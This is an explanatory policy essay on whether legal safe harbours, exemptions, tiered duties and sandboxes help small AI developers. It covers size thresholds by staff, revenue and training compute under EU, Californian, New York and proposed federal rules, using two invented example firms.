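# Safe harbours for small AI developers

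## Safe harbours and the small developers they are meant to protect

A safe harbour is a legal rule that shields a firm from some liability or penalty if the firm meets a stated standard. Several proposals for regulating artificial intelligence include one. Safe harbours appeal to small developers because a team that follows the listed practices knows in advance that it will avoid a particular fine or lawsuit. People disagree about whether this certainty is enough to keep small teams in business, and the disagreement begins with how compliance costs affect firms of different sizes.

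A company facing a new rule has to find out what the rule requires, change its product and keep records, and much of that work takes the same effort however much the company sells. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions from 2004, writes the total cost of a regulation as a fixed part plus a part that grows with size:

Total cost = FC + f(size)

Dividing the cost by the firm's size gives the burden per unit of business. The fixed part of that burden, FC/size, shrinks as the firm grows. If the fixed cost were $100,000, a ten-person team with $1 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of its revenue on it, while a firm with $1 billion would spend one ten-thousandth.

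Fathom and Andreessen Horowitz both have a stake in the outcome, and both object to a patchwork of state and local rules. Fathom, which promotes private certification of AI systems, warns that the patchwork could put small developers out of business. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, complains in *AI Model Facts* that a small team might have to provide safety data in some states, copyright information in another and warning labels in a third.

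Trebbi and Zhang's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* found that mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance work. The share was about 47% greater at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists fixed costs, lighter rules for small firms, and uneven enforcement as possible causes. Lighter rules and lax enforcement could both lower the average for small firms even if compliance is expensive for those that have to comply. The finding is therefore compatible with the argument that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms, but it counts against the claim that small firms always carry the heaviest load.

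### The safe harbour and its neighbours

American judges used "safe harbor" only for places where ships could shelter until the 1950s, according to Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*. The legal sense is now common. One example is E-Verify, a federal service that lets US employers check whether a new employee may legally work. As Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren’t Safe For All* (2025) explains, an employer who used the service when hiring faces no penalty if the employee later turns out to be ineligible. An employer can still rely on other proof, such as a green card. Morse (2025), in *The Truth About Safe Harbors*, treats this as typical: the rule establishes that particular facts comply with the law and leaves all other cases open. (The phrase also names legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems, which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor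 for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend; that is a different matter.)

Legislators can also go easier on small firms in other ways, which people often confuse with safe harbours. Fennick, an invented company with eight staff, sells clinics a tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency. Suppose a new law requires developers of such tools to test them for dangerous errors, document the tests and file a yearly report. Developers that fail to do so pay a fine, and injured patients can sue.

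An exemption would free Fennick from the testing and reporting because it has only eight staff, and Fennick would not have to prove anything about safety. A patient might still sue it, because an exemption from reporting does not remove liability for harm. Exemptions cost little to use, and Bradford's model supports them, but it assumes that the benefits of regulating a firm generally shrink with the firm's size. That assumption is weaker for software, because eight people can supply a tool to thousands of clinics. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, raises the more general concern that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them.

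Under a tiered duty, Fennick would still have to test and report, but in a lighter form, perhaps with a short template instead of a full report. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the smallest companies run a simplified version of the quality management system it requires for high-risk AI (*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025).

A regulatory sandbox is supervised testing with some rules relaxed. Fennick could try its tool in a few clinics while a regulator watched, and both would learn about the risks before a wider launch. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes a sandbox as a controlled setting for a limited period. After that period, Fennick would need another way to comply. It might also still be sued over harm caused during the test. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the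 EU AI Act* (2025) suggests that participants take out insurance to compensate third parties harmed by the experiment.

A right to cure would give Fennick a period, say 60 days, to fix a violation before the regulator could penalise it. That would help a team that missed a deadline or misread a form, but it would not lower the cost of complying or help a patient whom the tool had already injured.

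Under a safe harbour, Fennick would gain protection by showing that it follows a set of practices called the qualifying standard. A legislature might choose the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary US government guidance on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. Or it might accept a certificate from an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the state approves to assess AI systems against safety standards. Axios' *Independent AI safety panels* (2025) describes the second arrangement, in which companies volunteer for certification to a heightened standard of care and receive some protection from liability in return.

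European product law has something similar to a safe harbour, called the presumption of conformity. A product built to an official standard is assumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Developers may comply in other ways, but *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* cites research by Gornet and Maxwell on other product rules, which found that the presumption leaves every alternative slower and more expensive. A small firm that cannot follow the official standard may therefore gain little from being allowed to comply another way.

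### Who has to prove what

Safe harbours also differ in how they affect the burden of proof when somebody sues. The burden of proof is a party's duty to establish the facts it relies on. It matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the party that carries the burden then loses. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant carries it, so if a patient alleges that Fennick was careless and the evidence is evenly balanced, Fennick wins.

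An affirmative defence relies on facts outside the complaint, which the firm being sued must raise and prove itself. Defendants who want the court to consider such a defence must include it in their written answer, according to a guide from Stanislaus County Superior Court in California. Fennick would plead that it had followed the qualifying standard and then produce its test records. If the evidence on that point were evenly balanced, the defence would fail, although the patient would still have to prove the original claim. The law firm Pillsbury raised the possibility that certification under SB 813, a Californian bill, could support such a defence.

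A rebuttable presumption is an assumption in the firm's favour that the other side may overturn with evidence. If Fennick showed its certificate, the court would assume that it had taken proper care unless the patient showed otherwise. Courts disagree about how much the patient must do. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* (2014) requires the patient to prove that the assumption is more probably false than true, so the assumption stands if the evidence is evenly balanced. Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* (2018) requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that the assumption is false. The presumption then no longer applies, and the burden of proof stays with whoever had it at the start.

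Neither rule would help Fennick much in an ordinary negligence suit, because the patient would have to prove carelessness anyway. A legislature can strengthen the presumption by requiring more proof to overturn it. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would do this for verified AI systems by requiring "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct or of certain other failings, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

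### Three kinds of small developer

"Small AI developer" covers companies that do very different work and face different laws.

Fennick is an application builder, which means it makes a product on top of a model that another company trained and runs. The laws that apply to such a team usually depend on what the product is for. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that in EU law, duties for high-risk applications depend on how the system is used, while duties for the most powerful general models depend on computing power and capability. Older laws also apply. NTIA quotes a joint statement in which US consumer-protection, civil-rights and employment agencies said their existing powers extend to automated systems, so a start-up that sells a hiring tool has to consider discrimination law whether or not its state has passed an AI act. An application builder inherits some safety work from its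 supplier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that most closed models, which customers reach only through the owner's servers, come with some built-in protection such as content filters.

An open-weight team adapts or releases a model with publicly downloadable weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If the team puts the model into a product, the same use-based laws apply, and the team has to find or build more of the safety tools itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* reports that a lack of standard tools makes this slower and more expensive. Releasing a model also exposes the team to negligence claims, because strangers can remove the model's safeguards and the team often cannot see what they do with it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any liability regime for model developers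 would in practice hold open-weight developers liable however careful they had been, because a claimant could always argue that keeping the model closed would have allowed tighter controls. A court need not accept that argument, but a small team has reason to worry that one might.

Another kind of small developer is the compute-heavy lab, which has few staff but a very large computing budget. A dozen researchers with enough money can train a frontier model, one of the most capable general models. Laws on frontier developers usually start with the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The thresholds are 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California, according to the National Law Review, and a lab with few staff can still exceed them. Ball expects smaller firms that lack the means to comply to cross fixed thresholds eventually, because the amount of computation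 that marks the frontier today will soon be ordinary.

### Four conditions

A safe harbour can keep a small team in the market only if the team is eligible, it can afford to qualify, the protection is worth having, and compliance was what threatened the team's survival.

Eligibility depends heavily on how a legislature defines a developer. Ball designed his scheme for frontier companies, although he suggests that start-ups selling agents based on modified models might one day have their own verification body. The Ohio bill covers applications as well as models, so Fennick could apply. A team that does not qualify can end up worse off than if there were no safe harbour. In a case Morse studied, Texas told school districts that it would not flag them for audit if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrolment. Districts did not have to stay under that figure, but over the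 next decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%. Hospitals could similarly turn a voluntary AI certificate into a requirement by refusing to buy from any supplier without one.

Qualifying for a safe harbour has fixed costs of its own. Ball's proposal includes an annual audit, and a small company has to find the staff time for it whatever its sales. Outside specialists can help by developing one compliance package and selling it to many clients. Bradford cautions that their price is often the same across a range of firm sizes, so the smallest client still pays the most relative to its size. If a safe harbour replaced a $100,000 duty with a $90,000 audit, it would save a developer only $10,000.

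The protection is worth having only if it covers the claims a team is likely to face. Ball would shield certified developers from tort liability (liability for harm done to others) when somebody else misuses their model. If Fennick's own tool marked a heart attack as routine, the shield would not apply, because nobody would have misused the tool. Nor would it cover claims under consumer-protection or civil-rights law. A very small company may also be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay damages, and claimants tend to pursue richer defendants. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up that ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. He argues that if a firm's use of Manus had injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target. Protection would matter more if lawsuits became easier to bring. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that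 the CLAIM Act, proposed by US congresswoman Lori Trahan, would have that effect for third parties suing AI developers.

Courts can also narrow a protection after firms have come to rely on it. Davies traces this in an exemption that Congress gave the American garment industry in 1959, which let its unions use pressure tactics that the law forbade in other industries. The exemption began as a clear rule, but judges later applied it on a sliding scale that depended on the evidence. In 2003 a federal appeals court held that it did not release unions from their duty to represent members fairly.

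Advocates most often take for granted the link between compliance and survival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) recounts the argument that start-ups living on venture funding must choose between obeying the rules and staying competitive, but it describes the fatal effect only as alleged. A company can meet every eligibility test, pay for its audit, win full protection and still close because a larger rival gave the same product away. Evidence for the advocates' claim would have to show that the cost of regulation, rather than a shortage of customers or cash, led small teams to close, sell their companies or leave a market.

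## Who counts as small: limits by staff, revenue and computing power

Eligibility for a small-developer safe harbour usually depends on numerical limits. Legislators have measured a company's size by its staff, its revenue, and the computation used to train its models. A company can be tiny by one of these measures and among the largest in the world by another.

Two invented companies show how far the measures diverge. Fennick, the eight-person maker of the message-sorting tool, earns €1 million a year and has never trained a large model. Corrie is a research lab with 20 staff and no product. It has raised $2 billion from investors and spent $1.5 billion of that developing a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Corrie resembles a real lab, Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded and which raised $2 billion in 2025 with about 20 employees and no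 product.

### Staff: the European categories

EU law classifies companies by staff numbers and then by finances. A 2003 European Commission recommendation defines micro, small and medium-sized enterprises, and the AI Act uses these definitions for its concessions to smaller firms. In May 2025 the Commission added the small mid-cap, a category for companies too large for the other categories.

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
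|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | fewer than 10 | up to €2 million | up to €2 million |
| Small | fewer than 50 | up to €10 million | up to €10 million |
| Medium | fewer than 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | fewer than 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |

A company must stay under the staff limit but needs to meet only one of the two financial limits. Corrie has 20 staff and no turnover, so it is a small enterprise however much money it holds. If another company owns a quarter or more of a firm, the firm normally has to add some or all of the owner's staff and turnover to its own. This stops a large technology company from creating a small enterprise by spinning off a 20-person lab. But venture capital companies may own up to half of a start-up without this rule applying, and labs like Corrie raise their money from them.

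The categories matter most for fines. For many breaches of the AI Act, a larger company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two, so Fennick could be fined at most €30,000. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending several of the Act's concessions to small mid-caps.

For the most capable models, the EU AI Act sets its threshold by computing power rather than headcount. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Act's safety requirements bind every frontier company that trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP and deployed it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Corrie's status as a small enterprise would not exempt it from them.

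### Computation and revenue: the American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the text that Kodama and Chen quote, the statute's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. Corrie would be legally required to report an incident but would not face that penalty if it failed to do so.

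New York's RAISE Act originally used a spending test. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, so it would have covered Corrie. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with amendments that, according to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, aligned it more closely with California's law. The amended act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident, rather than California's 15 days. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful and consider the convergence more important. It is more important for a developer working in both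 states, but in dropping the spending test New York gave up the best measure for identifying a rich lab without customers.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires labs to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three statutes as apparently coordinated, but says no other US jurisdiction required such an audit when Pritzker signed the law. The audit requirement makes the size limit more important because an audit has a large fixed cost, unlike an incident report. Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists comparable bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

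In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would create a three-tier federal system. The limits below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the duties come from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each tier also includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
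|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
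| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The bill measures spending, which describes a lab like Corrie better than revenue does, but a company enters the large tier only if it passes both the spending and revenue tests. Corrie has spent $1.5 billion, yet it would stay in the lowest tier until its sales exceeded $50 million. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Congressman Scott Franklin praised the bill for covering only a handful of companies with the most powerful models and leaving start-ups alone. Corrie fits both descriptions, but because of the revenue test, the bill treats it mainly as a start-up despite its very powerful model.

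Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version does not override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

### Why a fixed compute line catches more firms over time

A rough calculation supports Ball's expectation that smaller firms will eventually cross a fixed compute limit. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many labs have used for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second if it runs at 40% of its peak speed. To reach 10^25 FLOP it would need

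10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 7 million hours. Thousands of chips can share that work. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the bill is $14 million, and for 10^26 FLOP it is $140 million. If the price of computation then halved every two years, 10^25 FLOP would cost $3.5 million after four years. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to this, but the final training run would be within the means of many start-ups that nobody would call frontier companies.

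Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary in the Commerce Department would review the limits at least every two years and could raise them to take account of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and inflation. Raising them would protect small developers from limits that have become too strict. But compute limits can also miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and the under secretary could not lower the limits to cover those models.

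The way the laws count computing power creates a further difficulty for open-weight teams. The FRONTIER Act adds the computation of the original training run to that of any fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) or other substantial modification. Suppose three people download a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tune it with 10^22 more. They have added one part in 20,000, but the total is well above the limit. A court could read the definition as covering only the team's own training or the whole total. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. An American legislature could copy that rule, which would probably help small open-weight teams more than a safe harbour, because they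 would not have to qualify for anything.

### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

The computing threshold became a matter of public dispute in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had circulated in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the draft defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The draft also had two tiers and a revenue test of $500 million.

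David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the draft's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that, as written, "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, he argued that better-funded labs could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

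Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier, and the falling cost of computation supports his word "eventually". His phrase "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to defend, because most start-ups, like Fennick, build on a model that somebody else trained. The draft would cover them only if courts took the broad reading of fine-tuning, and even then the revenue test would keep nearly all of them out of the upper tier. Whether the draft hurt them would then depend on how much the lower tier cost.

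Anthropic's published reply mostly concerned other complaints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino discussed overriding state laws, courts' power to block a model, and how much harm counts as catastrophic. He said that the harm threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

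Those complaints came from people who thought the draft too weak. For instance, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Sacks wanted the bill to cover fewer companies, and concessions to the safety advocates do not address his objection. A better answer would be that the EU already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a lab that sells there has to prepare for it anyway. But the EU allows for a waiver, and a lab that serves only American customers would gain nothing from having the same threshold in both places.

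### Bunching below the limit

Companies also tend to gather just below a size limit to avoid the duties above it, which is called bunching. Suppose a law imposes fixed compliance costs of $200,000 a year on companies with 50 or more staff, and each extra employee adds $20,000 to a growing company's yearly profit. A company with 49 staff would have to hire ten more people to cover the compliance costs. It would therefore stay at 49 if it had only enough work for 55, but grow past the limit if it had enough for 80.

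On a chart of firm sizes, this appears as unusually many firms with 49 staff and unusually few just above that. Economists estimate what the chart would look like without the limit, usually from the smooth pattern further from it. They then compare the two to estimate how costly firms find the duties.

In France, for example, many labour rules, including the duty to set up a works council, start at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that they clustered just below this limit. They fitted a model of the economy to the pattern and estimated that the rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to society at 3.4% of GDP if wages are slow to fall, as they are in France, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely. Workers lost most, and small firms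 were the main beneficiaries. Some of the clustering may not be real, since later work by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues suggests that some French firms under-report their staff.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used the same limit to study patents. The share of innovating firms dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Firms just under the limit also increased their patenting less than other firms did when demand in their export markets rose. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the economy lost more than 5% of its innovation, mostly small improvements rather than breakthroughs. An AI start-up would face a similar choice if building its next product meant hiring past a limit.

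American companies have stayed under size limits in other ways. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, let companies postpone an expensive review of their financial controls if their public float was under $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared companies that had a reason to stay below the limit with a control group between 2003 and 2008. Some companies in the first group invested less, paid more cash to shareholders, published more bad news and reported lower earnings.

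Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, examined several such limits that regulators introduced between 1992 and 2012. They used the bunching to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. Yet these costs explained only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed American companies. Firms can try hard to avoid a rule even when it isn't the main reason that firms disappear, and this may also be true of AI start-ups.

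The incentive to bunch just below a limit depends on the cost of compliance relative to the company's size. It should be weak at the FRONTIER Act's upper limits. If an audit cost $5 million, it would be 0.5% of the $1 billion in spending that puts a developer in the large tier, and few labs would give up growth to avoid it. But computation is easier to control than headcount or share prices. A lab plans a training run in advance and could aim for 9 × 10^25 FLOP, leaving room for later fine-tuning. It would do so only if the duties cost more than the lost performance was worth.

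### Sharp and gradual limits

A legislature can weaken the incentive by phasing in duties as companies grow. In the example of the 49-person company, suppose $40,000 of the cost began at 50 staff and another $40,000 at each of 60, 70, 80 and 90. Two new employees would cover the cost of each step, so few companies would stop growing. Texas similarly grades its cybersecurity safe harbour by headcount. But some duties, such as commissioning an audit, cannot be split into stages, and each additional step gives a small company another limit to watch.

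Legislators can also measure a developer's size over more than one year. An EU company normally changes category only after it has crossed a limit for two years in a row. The FRONTIER Act measures revenue and spending over 36 months and gives a developer that becomes large at least 90 days to publish its framework. California counts a single calendar year, so one very good year can move a lab into the upper tier. A longer period helps most when growth is temporary, because a lab that keeps growing only gets extra time to prepare before it faces the same duties.

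### Small developers outside the frontier laws

Fennick has trained nothing near 10^25 FLOP, let alone 10^26, so SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. A safe harbour from penalties under one of these laws would therefore not help Fennick. A politician who adds a safe harbour "for small developers" to a frontier bill is mostly offering protection to companies that are already exempt.

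Corrie already escapes the civil penalty in California. It would have more use for a safe harbour under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, because the bill sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of its reporting duties, and some of those duties apply to every frontier developer. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend Corrie's model in an emergency, regardless of Corrie's revenue. The bill requires only very large developers to be verified by an IVO, so Corrie would not need verification to comply.

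Fennick's legal risks come from negligence claims and from the laws that govern how clinics use its tool. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but it preserved generally applicable laws and state rules on how businesses use AI. Fennick would therefore still have faced most of the patchwork of state laws that Andreessen Horowitz complains about on behalf of small teams. A safe harbour could help Fennick only if it applied to the laws Fennick faces, as Ohio's bill might.

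## The standards a developer must meet

The work needed to enter a safe harbour depends on the qualifying standard the legislature picks. Under some standards, a company keeps its own records without knowing whether a court will accept them. Others require an outside audit or a legal declaration.

### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 outcomes under them.

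Fennick would start with governance by naming the person responsible for the tool's safety and recording who may approve a release. It would then map the risks by describing what the tool is for, which clinics use it and how it could hurt somebody, for example by ranking a message about chest pain as routine. It could measure that risk by running the tool on old messages that a nurse had already sorted. Fennick might manage the risk by sending every message that mentions chest pain straight to a nurse, and it would keep checking the tool after release.

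Suppose the test includes 100 urgent messages and the tool misses three of them. The framework has no pass mark, so Fennick has to decide for itself whether a 3% miss rate is acceptable. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, and the framework does not specify how many more messages would be enough.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers systems that produce text, images or other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. If Fennick's tool runs on a language model, the relevant risks include confabulation (false content stated confidently) and faults in components from other companies. Fennick would not need to take every action, but it would be wise to record why it left some out.

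NIST does not certify anyone, so to prove that it followed the framework, Fennick would assemble a file that matches each outcome to a test record, a policy or a decision. A judge might then have to decide whether the file was good enough, for instance under the Texas AI law that ties a defence to the profile.

### ISO/IEC 42001

A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for a management system, which is the set of policies and routines a company uses to control its AI work.

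The company first decides which products and activities the system will cover. Its leaders adopt an AI policy, and staff assess both the risks and the possible effects on people outside the company. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records about training data. The company writes a statement explaining which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest. After running the system for a while, it carries out an internal audit and a management review.

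An outside certification body then audits the company in two stages. The auditors first review the documents, then check whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

The standard applies to organisations of any size. A small company can write shorter documents, but it still has to complete every step, and some steps are awkward for a company of eight. For example, the internal auditor has to be impartial, but everyone at Fennick may have worked on the tool, so Fennick would probably have to hire somebody to do the audit.

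A certificate shows that a company has a working process for managing AI risks, but not that a particular product is safe, and a regulator may want a different process. The EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. A company that holds the certificate can reuse some of the work in Europe, but does not get a presumption of conformity.

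### The EU's harmonised standards

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk AI concern the product. If Fennick's tool counted as high-risk, the company would have to manage its risks, check its data, keep logs, let people oversee it and make it suitably accurate and secure. Fennick would also have to document all this in a technical file and run a quality management system. It would then assess the tool against the Act, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, but an outside body must assess many medical devices.

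The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is about as vague as NIST's framework. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such words into technical instructions. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them for ten areas, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a finished standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a public authority that doubts a developer's compliance has to disprove it.

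The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it became applicable on October 14, after the Commission published its decision. Other standards are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for example, was still a draft open for comment in May.

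If Fennick follows EN 18286, a regulator has to presume that its quality management system is adequate, but can still object that the tool misses too many urgent messages. Accuracy may also be harder to standardise than quality management. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, point to AI's dependence on data and its stochastic behaviour, which means that a tool that sorts a message correctly once may get the same message wrong the next time.

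### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, before developers had the standards they needed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, acknowledges that the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. It entered into force on July 27, less than a week before the deadline.

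The amendments postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to the law firm COBALT. The Act's list of stand-alone systems includes tools for triaging emergency patients, so the earlier date would apply to Fennick's tool if it were one of these. The later date would apply if the tool were a medical device that needed outside assessment.

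Several of the changes concern smaller firms:

- **Documentation.** Small and medium-sized enterprises could already provide their technical documentation in a simplified form. Small mid-caps now can too. The Commission has to produce a standard form, and outside assessors must accept it.
- **Quality management.** The amendments let all small and medium-sized enterprises, not only microenterprises, use the simplified quality management system.
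- **Sandboxes.** Small firms and small mid-caps get priority access to any sandbox that the AI Office sets up.
- **Training.** Companies of every size must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Fennick gains nothing from the wider quality management option because it is a microenterprise, though a company with 40 staff would gain more. For Fennick, the delay matters most, but only if the missing standards arrive in time to be useful.

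The reliefs are tiered duties, which reduce a small developer's paperwork but do not protect it if its product does not meet the standard. For example, the amended Act lets a company fit its quality management system to its size, but still requires the rigour needed for a compliant product. Fennick would still have to test its tool on urgent messages, even if it could use a simplified form.

Article 62 of the Act also requires national governments to offer small firms training and a channel for questions, and assessors' fees must reflect a firm's size. The AI Office provides templates and an information platform. Governments must also help small firms take part in writing standards, which is difficult for a company that can't spare an engineer for committee meetings. According to the European Commission, one EU programme has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, or roughly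 €8,000 each. That would cover some travel and a few weeks' work, but not several years on a committee.

Another amendment could help application builders in particular. Fennick cannot document a model it did not train, so it depends on information from its supplier. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access Fennick needs to comply.

Members of ACT, a trade group, had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), ACT welcomes the package for addressing several of their concerns but notes that gaps remain.

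### The code for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have a separate code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A developer that signs it fills in a standard form describing its model and adopts a policy for respecting copyright. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, normally those above the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

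If Corrie released its model in Europe, all three chapters would be relevant. Corrie would write a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, send the AI Office a report on the model and report serious incidents. The safety chapter lets smaller firms comply in simpler ways, but a lab with 20 staff would still need people who could test for dangerous capabilities.

Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can use it to demonstrate compliance. However, the European Commission notes that only harmonised standards carry the presumption of conformity. Corrie would therefore know what the AI Office expects, but would not have the presumption that Fennick gets from EN 18286.

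### Ball's certificate

Ball's 2025 proposal would let private bodies set most of the standards. A government commission would license several of these bodies, and each would write its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer that passed one body's audit would receive a certificate protecting it from tort suits over misuse.

Ball defends this exchange by comparing AI with electricity and the telephone. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company for carrying the fraudster's call, and Ball thinks general-purpose AI deserves similar treatment because its possible misuses are just as varied. But a power company cannot tell what a customer intends to do with electricity, whereas many AI developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a governance system should encourage.

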